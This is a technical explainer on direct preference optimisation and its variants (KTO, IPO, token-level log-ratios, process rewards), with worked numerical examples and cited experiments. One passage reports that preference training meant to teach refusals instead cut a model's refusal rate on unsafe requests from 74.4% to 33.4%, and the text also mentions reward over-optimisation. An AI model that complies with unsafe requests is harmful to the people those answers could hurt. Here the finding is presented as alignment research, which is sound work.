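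According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the chi-squared penalty leads to a variant of DPO that is provably robust to over-optimisation, the tendency of a policy to exploit errors in the learned reward. However, Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which the ordinary KL penalty worked best among the f-divergences.

### Ratings of single responses

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down label concerns one response, so there is no second reward to subtract. Suppose that a person gives a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - c)$, where $c$ is the person's standard. Writing the reward in terms of the policy gives

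$$\sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x) - c\big)$$

and the partition function remains. If $c = 1$ in the example, C gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time. Leaving out $\beta \log Z(x)$ would give 49%.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on labels of this kind. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) compares it with DPO and explains that KTO requires only a label for whether each response is desirable. Any such method has to estimate or assume a zero point for each prompt, since it cannot rely on the cancellation.

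Subtracting the numerical ratings of two responses to the same prompt gives the size of the gap between them, whereas a preference label only gives their order. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds this gap to each preference pair. One of its losses adds to the DPO loss a penalty on the squared difference between the rating gap and the implicit reward gap. The partition function cancels in both the DPO loss and the penalty. Subtraction also removes the absolute level of the ratings, so ratings of 9 and 8 leave the same gap as ratings of 2 and 1.

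### Why implicit rewards are not comparable across prompts

For responses to two different prompts, the difference in true reward is

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = \hat r_{\pi^*}(x_1,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x_2,y_2) + \beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$$

and the last two terms cancel only by coincidence. Suppose that a second prompt has two possible responses, both with a reward of 10. The soft-optimal policy has no reason to depart from the reference, so both have an implicit reward of zero. Response C to the first prompt has a reward of only 2, yet its implicit reward is 0.97. Ranking all the responses together by implicit reward would put C above the two excellent ones.

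The quantity $\beta \log Z(x)$ lies between the average reward of the reference policy's responses and the highest reward available. In the example it is 1.03, between the average of 0.70 and the maximum of 2. An implicit reward is therefore a score relative to what the reference policy already does on that prompt. It can be used to rank answers to the same prompt, but using a single cut-off to remove poor responses from a whole dataset would penalise prompts on which the reference policy was already good.

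Explicit reward models have a milder form of this problem. If the training pairs always share a prompt, the loss does not determine the reward offsets between prompts, which then depend on the network's initial weights and its tendency to treat similar prompts alike. Data comparing answers to different prompts would determine the offsets up to one overall constant. An explicit reward model could use such data without modification, but DPO would need an extra function of the prompt to stand in for $\beta \log Z(x)$.

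Prompts can also differ in how noisy people's judgements are. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model in which the choice probability is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

and $q(x)$ is the noise level for the prompt. A prompt-dependent offset still cancels here, but the divisor does not. A reward difference of 2 with $q = 2$ produces the same choices as a difference of 1 with $q = 1$. If the noise varies, even reward differences are not comparable from prompt to prompt.

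Khorasani and colleagues estimated a relative scale for each prompt, using labels for how strongly people preferred the chosen response. Most prompts had only one pair of responses, which is too little to estimate a separate scale, so the researchers trained one small network on all the prompts together. They combined the scale with larger target differences for strong preferences and an adjustment for response length. A reward model rated the resulting 8-billion-parameter model's responses above those of a model trained with DPO 68% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on another. These figures measure the combined effect of all three changes, not the contribution of the scale alone. The fitted scale may also reflect errors other than disagreement between people.

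### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends on the chosen and rejected responses only through the difference between their log-probabilities, so it does not determine either probability on its own. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. But the model has become less likely to write the response people preferred, and a probability of 0.14 has moved to responses that nobody compared.

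Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. It can be harmless, for instance if the probability moves to a better wording of the same answer. Viano and colleagues point out that a model should become less likely to write either response if both are poor, but should learn from both if both are good. A preference label does not distinguish between these cases.

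Earlier researchers had blamed the phenomenon on limited model capacity, on the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or on the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested a setting without most of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then trained each with DPO on a single random prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of tokens. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. The table gives averages for some of the pairs.

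| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

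So training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results for models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation starts with how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, and each token has a list of weights $W$. The token's score is the product $W \cdot h$, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. For one-token answers, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. If the two tokens have similar meanings, their weights are similar, and the subtraction cancels most of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

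Suppose the weights are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). A step of (−1, −1) changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +1. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, a similarity measure computed from the network's internal activations. Training on a pair with a higher score should lower the probability of the chosen response more. On two standard preference datasets, the CHES score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

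They then used preference pairs to train models to refuse unsafe requests. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

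These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest, but the underlying ambiguity remains in newer work. Viano and colleagues (2026) motivate their use of ratings partly by likelihood displacement. Their two best methods had higher average win rates than DPO across three reference models, but displacement could still be occurring. A rating gap gives more information about how far apart the two probabilities should be, but it still does not determine how high they should be.

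### Preferences that always go one way

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified another weakness of DPO's loss in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose people always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference a probability of one only if the reward difference is infinite. The soft-optimal policy then never produces $y_2$, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect on the outcome.

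Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Many preference datasets have one label for each pair and one pair for each prompt. For such a pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite $h$. Increasing $\beta$ makes the loss flatten out sooner but doesn't create such a minimum. With $\beta = 1$, the loss reaches 0.05 when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen 20-fold. With $\beta = 0.1$, they have to rise by a factor of about $10^{13}$.

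More comparisons can produce a finite answer. For freely adjustable rewards, the best Bradley-Terry fit is finite if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group sometimes beats the other. A prompt with a single labelled pair fails this test. Hu and colleagues show that the minimum then does not depend on the reference policy, for DPO or for its variants with other f-divergences. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) connects this problem to likelihood displacement. It concludes that if every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair, any policy minimises the loss if it gives rejected responses zero probability and chosen ones some positive probability, however small.

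Two-stage training would have the same problem if its reward model fitted the data perfectly, since it uses the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that it usually avoids this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. This is one possible reason why two-stage training does better in practice, and it doesn't depend on whether rewards are simpler to learn than policies.

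Models trained with DPO still resemble their reference policies. Hu and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, limited capacity and other constraints on training. The length of training and the step size therefore help keep the model close to its reference policy, a role the derivation assigns to $\beta$.

### IPO and the replies to it

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO implicitly maximises. Their general objective is the average of some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, taking the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives the objective behind DPO, because the log-odds of beating another response equal the difference between the two rewards, and averaging over the other response subtracts only a constant for each prompt. But log-odds grow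 without limit as the probability approaches 1, so raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.33% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed one. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against the comparison policy. Azar and colleagues turn this into a loss for preference pairs by treating each label as a target for $h$. The target is $1/\beta$ for the pair in its labelled order and zero for the pair in reverse. Adding the two squared errors gives

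$$(h - 1/\beta)^2 + h^2 = 2\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the IPO loss is the average of $\big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ over the data. The prompt-dependent term cancels inside $h$ as before. Unlike DPO's, this loss rises again if $h$ passes the target. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response by 148.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference and everyone prefers $y_1$, IPO gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO pushes it towards 1 in both cases. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses with one label for each pair, where one response won both its comparisons. DPO converged on that response at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. These examples isolate the mechanism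 well, but they involve three or four possible actions and no language model.

Bounding the reward also changes the goal. In the example with A, B and C, the average win rates against an opponent chosen uniformly at random are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. IPO's implicit rewards therefore differ by 0.20 between consecutive responses, although the true rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, IPO's ideal policy has probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, so A remains the most likely response, whereas DPO's ideal policy gives A only 0.18. The same $\beta$ keeps the policy much closer to the reference in IPO than in DPO. IPO also does not recover the Bradley-Terry rewards, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

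*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two probabilities, not how far the policy moves from the reference. If both responses start at 0.10 and the target ratio is 148, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0034 meet that target, and so do 0.005 and 0.000034. With few pairs for each prompt, many policies minimise the loss, and some are far from the reference. The objection is sound, and experiments by Razin and colleagues support it. When they repeated their one-token tests with IPO instead of DPO, the probability of the chosen token again fell.

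Offline pairs alone cannot fix the level. Hu and colleagues propose a loss that adds a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the reference policy. The penalty applies to the probability of each sampled response separately, so it grows if the policy makes the reference's usual answers much less likely.

Another option is online training, where responses that gain probability can appear in later comparisons and people can reject them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that minimising the IPO loss on fresh responses from the model is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play, meaning a policy that could not do better against itself by changing its answers. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with additional constraints, and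 the guarantees for its online version do not depend on how well the initial data cover the responses the policy will eventually produce.

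## Why the implicit reward behaves like a value function

The derivations so far treated a response as a single choice with one probability and one reward. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token has its own log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that, in the soft-optimal policy, each of these log-ratios measures how much a token improves the prospects of the finished response. Those prospects depend partly on what the reference policy tends to write next, so even a simple reward can require complicated token probabilities.

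### Solving for the best token, from the end backwards

The prefix at position $t$, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. Choosing a token gives the next prefix, $s_{t+1}$. The horizon is the number of tokens left before the response ends. People judge complete responses, so we assume that the whole reward arrives with the last token.

The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

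$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The best choice for an early token depends on what comes later, so it is easiest to start at the end. The soft Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the value of choosing token $a$ after prefix $s$. At the last position every token completes a response, and its Q-value is the reward of that response. Choosing the last token is then the same problem as choosing among the responses A, B and C earlier, with $Q$ in place of the reward. The maximum of the objective has the same form as before, and it is the soft value of the prefix:

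$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

One position earlier, each token leads to a prefix whose soft value we now know, and that is the token's Q-value. Repeating the step all the way back to the prompt gives

$$Q(s_t, a) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } a \text{ completes the response } y \\ V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ followed by $a$. The soft-optimal policy at every position is

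$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting the recursion into itself removes the intermediate steps:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The average is over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. For the prompt alone, $V$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the soft value extends the partition function from prompts to prefixes and is just as infeasible to compute exactly.

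### A reward that ignores the first token

Suppose each response has two tokens. The first is "a" or "b", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The second is "good" or "bad", and the reference model gives "good" a probability of 0.9 after "a" and 0.1 after "b". The reward is 2 if the response ends in "good" and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 1$.

The Q-value of the first token is the soft value of the prefix it creates:

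$$Q(x, \text{a}) = \log(0.9\,e^2 + 0.1) = 1.91, \qquad Q(x, \text{b}) = \log(0.1\,e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$$

The reward does not depend on the first token, yet the two Q-values differ by 1.42. The soft-optimal policy chooses "a" with probability 0.80 because it can then get the reward while staying close to the reference. To get the same reward after "b", it would have to raise the probability of "good" far above the reference's 0.1, which incurs a large penalty.

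If the reference wrote "good" half the time after either token, both Q-values would be 1.43 and the policy would leave the probability of "a" at 0.5. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the reference's probabilities differ. A grader can score these responses from the last word alone, but a policy also has to reflect how likely the reference is to write "good" after each opening.

This effect persists when the penalty is weaker. With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly every response ends in "good", but the policy chooses "a" 90% of the time because 90% of the reference's "good" responses start with "a". With $\beta = 10$, the policy stays near the reference everywhere and chooses "a" 54% of the time.

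### Token log-ratios as advantages

Rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives the meaning of a token's log-ratio:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is an advantage, the value of a token minus the value of the prefix before it. Adding up the advantages over a response cancels nearly everything, because each token's Q-value is the soft value of the next prefix. Only the two ends remain:

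$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)\big] = r(x,y) - V(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is the implicit reward of the whole response, as before. In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.43.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum | Soft-optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, good | 0.45 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| a, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 | 0.01 |
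| b, good | 0.05 | 2 | −0.94 | 1.51 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| b, bad | 0.45 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 | 0.11 |

Like the reward, the sums depend only on the last word, but the individual token log-ratios also depend on the prefix. "Good" gets 1.51 after "b" and only 0.09 after "a", where it was already almost certain. A token's log-ratio therefore measures how far the token changes what we could already expect from the prefix, rather than how good the token is in itself.

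After any number of tokens, the running total of the log-ratios equals the soft value of the current prefix minus that of the prompt, so it works as a value function for unfinished text. Whether a policy needs more comparisons than a reward model to learn these values is a separate question, since training starts from a network that already behaves like the reference model.

The identity also helps explain why DPO can make chosen responses less likely. The implicit reward, averaged over responses sampled from the reference, equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policies differ (−0.43 in the example). Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often make the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and in that case the average log-probability of such responses must fall. This can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues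 also saw the fall in models without that fine-tuning.

### Logits as Q-values

Logits are a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, and the softmax is the step that turns them into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Write $\ell$ for the logits of the soft-optimal policy and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference. Then

$$\beta\big[\ell(a \mid s) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big] = Q(s,a) + c(s)$$

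where $c(s)$ depends on the prefix but not on the token, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *From r to Q*, the Q-function also includes $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ for the current token. With that definition, $\beta$ times the policy's own logits equals the Q-function up to a shift, without subtracting the reference's logits. The first-token Q-values in the example become 1.22 and −0.20, and a softmax of these numbers again gives "a" a probability of 0.80.

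Rafailov and colleagues also prove that token rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one, so the logits of any language model are the soft Q-function of some reward. This extends the earlier result that every policy is soft-optimal for its own implicit reward.

The relation does not make logits easy to train as Q-values, however. *ShiQ*, a 2025 paper that adapts Q-learning to language models, reports that applying the usual Q-learning update directly to the logits is ineffective. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, instead learn the regularised Q-function explicitly and use it to steer an unchanged reference policy. This separates the two factors in the formula for $\pi^*$, but the learned Q-function would still have to equal 1.91 and 0.49 in the example, because those values depend on the reference policy's behaviour.

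### The freedom that shaping leaves

Preferences do not determine how much reward each token earns. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ of the prefix, called a potential, and define new token rewards

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole response. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons. The best policy doesn't change either, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Changes of this kind are called potential-based shaping. The constant $f(x)$ that cancelled between whole responses is the special case in which each response is a single token.

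If $\Phi$ in the example is 1 after "a", −3 after "b" and 0 for the prompt, then "a" earns 1 and "good" after it earns 1, while "b" earns −3 and "good" after it earns 5. Both responses still earn 2 in total, people make the same choices between them, and the soft-optimal policy is the same. If a judge awarded points token by token, no number of comparisons between finished responses would reveal how the judge divided the points among the tokens.

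DPO's log-ratio is the version with $\Phi = V$. It is the only version in which every prefix has a soft value of zero, just as DPO's implicit reward was the only member of its equivalence class with a partition function of one. Rafailov and colleagues show that this form can represent the preferences arising from any token-level reward. Two given models therefore determine the log-ratios, but using these as token rewards is only one of many conventions for dividing the same total among the tokens.

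Limited data adds a different ambiguity. Suppose we know only that the response "b, good" has a total log-ratio of 0.57. Training might have lowered the probability of "b" from 0.5 to 0.20 and raised that of "good" after it from 0.1 to 0.45, or it might have left "b" unchanged and raised "good" only to 0.18. Comparisons covering all four responses would show which change occurred, but a real dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why training on totals only weakly identifies each token's share.

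### Reading credit from a trained model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for meaningful token values in Pythia 2.8B, a small language model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors, although the training labels had compared only whole summaries. The result is suggestive, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

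They also tested a consequence of the theory for search. A program that looks a few tokens ahead should prefer the partial response with the highest total of rewards and penalties so far plus the soft value of what follows. For a soft-optimal policy, this total equals $\beta$ times the log-probability of the partial response, plus a constant for the prompt. Beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, should therefore do the same job as searching with a separate value model.

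Beam search with five beams raised the summaries' win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. Using more beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. A more thorough search should not lower the win rate if the values are right, so the learned policy evidently gave high values to some poor, long summaries.

### Process rewards without step labels

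A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Step labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, samples several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the correct answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, one problem takes 80 extra samples.

The log-ratio method of *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* needs labels only for complete solutions. The study used eight solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 33,000 problems, with $\beta = 0.05$, and scored each step by summing its tokens' log-ratios. The paper proves that the running total is an exponential average of the model's implicit reward over the reference model's continuations. This average, called the soft value, lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. After "b" in the example, the average reward is 0.2, the maximum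 is 2 and the soft value is 0.49. Sampling continuations can estimate either the average or the maximum, and the paper argues that a value in between may be more accurate than both.

However, the proof concerns the reward defined by the two models, and any pair of models defines such a reward, so experiments are needed to establish whether the values match real chances of success.

In the main experiment, three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, and a reward model picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. Average accuracy across the models and sample sizes was 50.4% for a log-ratio trained with DPO and 47.8% for the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd. A second log-ratio, trained with an ordinary classification loss, reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as this second log-ratio.

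These figures show that the scores help in choosing solutions, but they are weaker evidence for the advantage identity. A single attempt was right 39.1% of the time on average. Scoring solutions by the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training and no reference, raised this to 45.8%, more than half of the improvement. Leaving the reference out of the trained model's score made little difference, although the score is then no longer an advantage.

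The models that were best at scoring answers were also bad at solving the problems themselves. DPO training cut the share of problems Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO produced the worst scorer of the methods tested, but it was the only method that improved the model's own answers, to 46.6% correct. Likelihood displacement is a likely explanation for the drop under DPO.

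### How accurate the values are

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) directly compares how models value unfinished text. Each model received only the first half of two responses and predicted which complete response people preferred. Ordinary explicit reward models, across seven base models, were right 48–60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Log-ratios trained with a DPO-style loss were right 74–80% of the time. Explicit models usually learn nothing about unfinished text because their loss uses only the output at the last token, whereas a log-ratio sums contributions from every token.

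Explicit reward models can also learn to predict how a response will turn out. Nikulkov added loss terms that pull the output at each token towards the next output and the final one, which is how reinforcement learning usually trains value functions. Accuracy halfway through the response rose to 88.9% for the largest model, Qwen3 32B, compared with 78.3% for the log-ratio. The log-ratio remained better for the two smallest models. So the log-ratio contains information about the outcome, but it is not unique in this despite the token-level identity, and at larger sizes a directly trained value function is more accurate.

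Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is harder. ProcessBench tests this on mathematics problems, with scores out of 100 that account for both missed errors and false alarms. Nikulkov reports 43.2 for an 8-billion-parameter log-ratio model trained with DPO and 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The difference in size may explain part of the gap.

Gao and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping the log-ratio and changing only its training target. Their method trains the running total, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict the final outcome at every prefix. On Qwen3-0.6B, this scored 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a log-ratio trained with DPO. On Qwen3-8B, the ProcessBench score rose from 42.4 to 45.6, while choosing among complete solutions barely improved, from 46.7% to 46.8%. These results support their claim that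 training on totals can get the totals right and the shares wrong. But ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training solutions, so part of the gap may come from poor generalisation to that format.

They also tested single tokens by cutting solutions to MATH problems at random points, trying the five most likely next tokens, and completing each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The prefix value after the new token predicted success moderately well, with a successful branch having a higher value than a failed one about 64% of the time. But the change in value from that one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. Even exact advantages might correlate weakly here, since few single tokens decide whether a long solution succeeds and each branch had only one completion. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer much from the log-ratio of one token, even in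 a model trained on prefixes.

### Token credit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right. Process rewards can give different tokens different credit. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025) describes PRIME, a method that gets such rewards from a log-ratio model and keeps updating that model on the policy's latest solutions, using only labels for final answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME combines the token rewards with the outcome reward, comparing each solution with the average of the others for the same problem. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved on the supervised model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks.

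That comparison does not separate the effect of token credit from the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole. Gao and colleagues provide a better comparison, whose baseline is outcome-only training with GRPO, which scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Outcome only | PRIME | Outcome plus DPO log-ratio | Outcome plus prefix-trained log-ratio |
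|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

PRIME helped both Qwen models and hurt both Llama models. The DPO log-ratio helped two models and hurt the other two. Only the log-ratio trained on prefixes helped all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. In principle, accurate token values should make learning faster without changing which solutions are best, while inaccurate ones can reward the wrong tokens. We would therefore expect mixed results like these from log-ratios trained only on totals if their token values are partly right.

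### Weighting tokens in the DPO loss

Several methods from 2026 feed token values back into DPO. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses the token log-ratios to score risk and adds a correction to the loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies to models that process images. It gives more weight to tokens in preferred responses that the model seems to have predicted from the surrounding text instead of the image.

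Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) weight each token in *Se-DPO* by the size of its log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that token. They found that the tokens with the largest log-ratios change during ordinary DPO training, with only 56% overlap between the most important tokens early and late in training. Log-ratios also fluctuated more between checkpoints where the reference model was uncertain. Their method therefore recalculates the weights throughout training.

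Weighting the tokens breaks the cancellation that made the total equal the reward. Suppose the first token has a weight of 1.5 and the second 0.5. For the soft-optimal policy in the example, the weighted sum is 0.76 for "a, good" and −0.66 for "b, good", although both have a reward of 2. The prompt's partition function no longer explains the whole difference between a response's score and its reward, because terms for later prefixes remain and differ between the two responses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their loss only an approximation, and that shaping makes the token rewards non-unique.

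Weighting tokens this way can still work well in practice. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preferences supplied by the reward model ArmoRM, the method won 50.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 40.8% for DPO. Weights computed once and then frozen gave 41.2%, so most of the gain came from updating them. But the model's average rating on MT-Bench, another test of instruction following, was 6.9, against 8.2 with DPO. The higher win rate may mean that the weights are useful for training, but it does not show that they identify the tokens people cared about.

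## When fitting a policy and fitting a reward model give the same answer

DPO and two-stage training sometimes return exactly the same policy from the same preference pairs, even though a policy's token log-ratios can be more complicated than the underlying reward. Swamy and colleagues prove two theorems about when this happens, and several later papers examine what goes wrong when their assumptions fail.

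### Two equivalence theorems

The first theorem leaves out the reference policy. Direct fitting then uses $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward of a response. The second stage of two-stage training maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, with $\beta = 1$. The two methods return the same policy if:

- both use the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss;
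- the reward class matches the policy class, so that the functions the explicit reward model can express are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies;
- every optimisation reaches its exact optimum;
- each optimum is unique.

The theorem holds whatever people's true reward is, even if it lies outside the class, and for any amount and coverage of data.

The first step of the proof shows that fitting the reward model and fitting the policy give the same function, $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, because both minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. Statisticians call this the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterisation. For example, if a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses, we can estimate the probability of heads as 0.8 or the odds as 4 to 1, and both describe the same coin. The second step trains a policy on $\hat r$. The best policy is proportional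 to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ is in the policy class, reinforcement learning returns it.

The second theorem adds the reference policy. DPO's implicit rewards now have the form $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while the explicit reward class still consists of the functions $\log \pi$, so the two classes can differ. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a realisability assumption, which requires the policy class to contain both the policy that fits the data best among all possible policies when fitted with the reference and the one that fits best without it.

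In the example with responses A, B and C, the fit without a reference gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which is DPO's policy. The proof fails for a policy class that contains only one of these two policies.

This assumption is unnecessary if the explicit reward class matches the implicit rewards $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the original two steps then work again. Shi and colleagues prove that the methods perform equally well in this case, even if the true reward and the soft-optimal policy both lie outside their classes.

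Real training meets few of these conditions exactly. Starting the explicit reward model and the policy from the same network does not give them the same function class, because the two compute their scores differently. The best fit is often not unique either. If no comparison includes response A, for example, every reward for A fits equally well. Swamy and colleagues note that the two methods then share the same set of optima, but two training runs can still end at different optima. In their experiments, two-stage training still did better even though both methods had the same data and starting network.

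They also prove a related result for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each demonstration as the chosen response and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its average update equals that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning for any model class. Because a policy's probabilities always sum to one, the changes in its log-probabilities average zero over its own samples, so the rejected samples contribute nothing on average.

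### Why a reward model cannot add information

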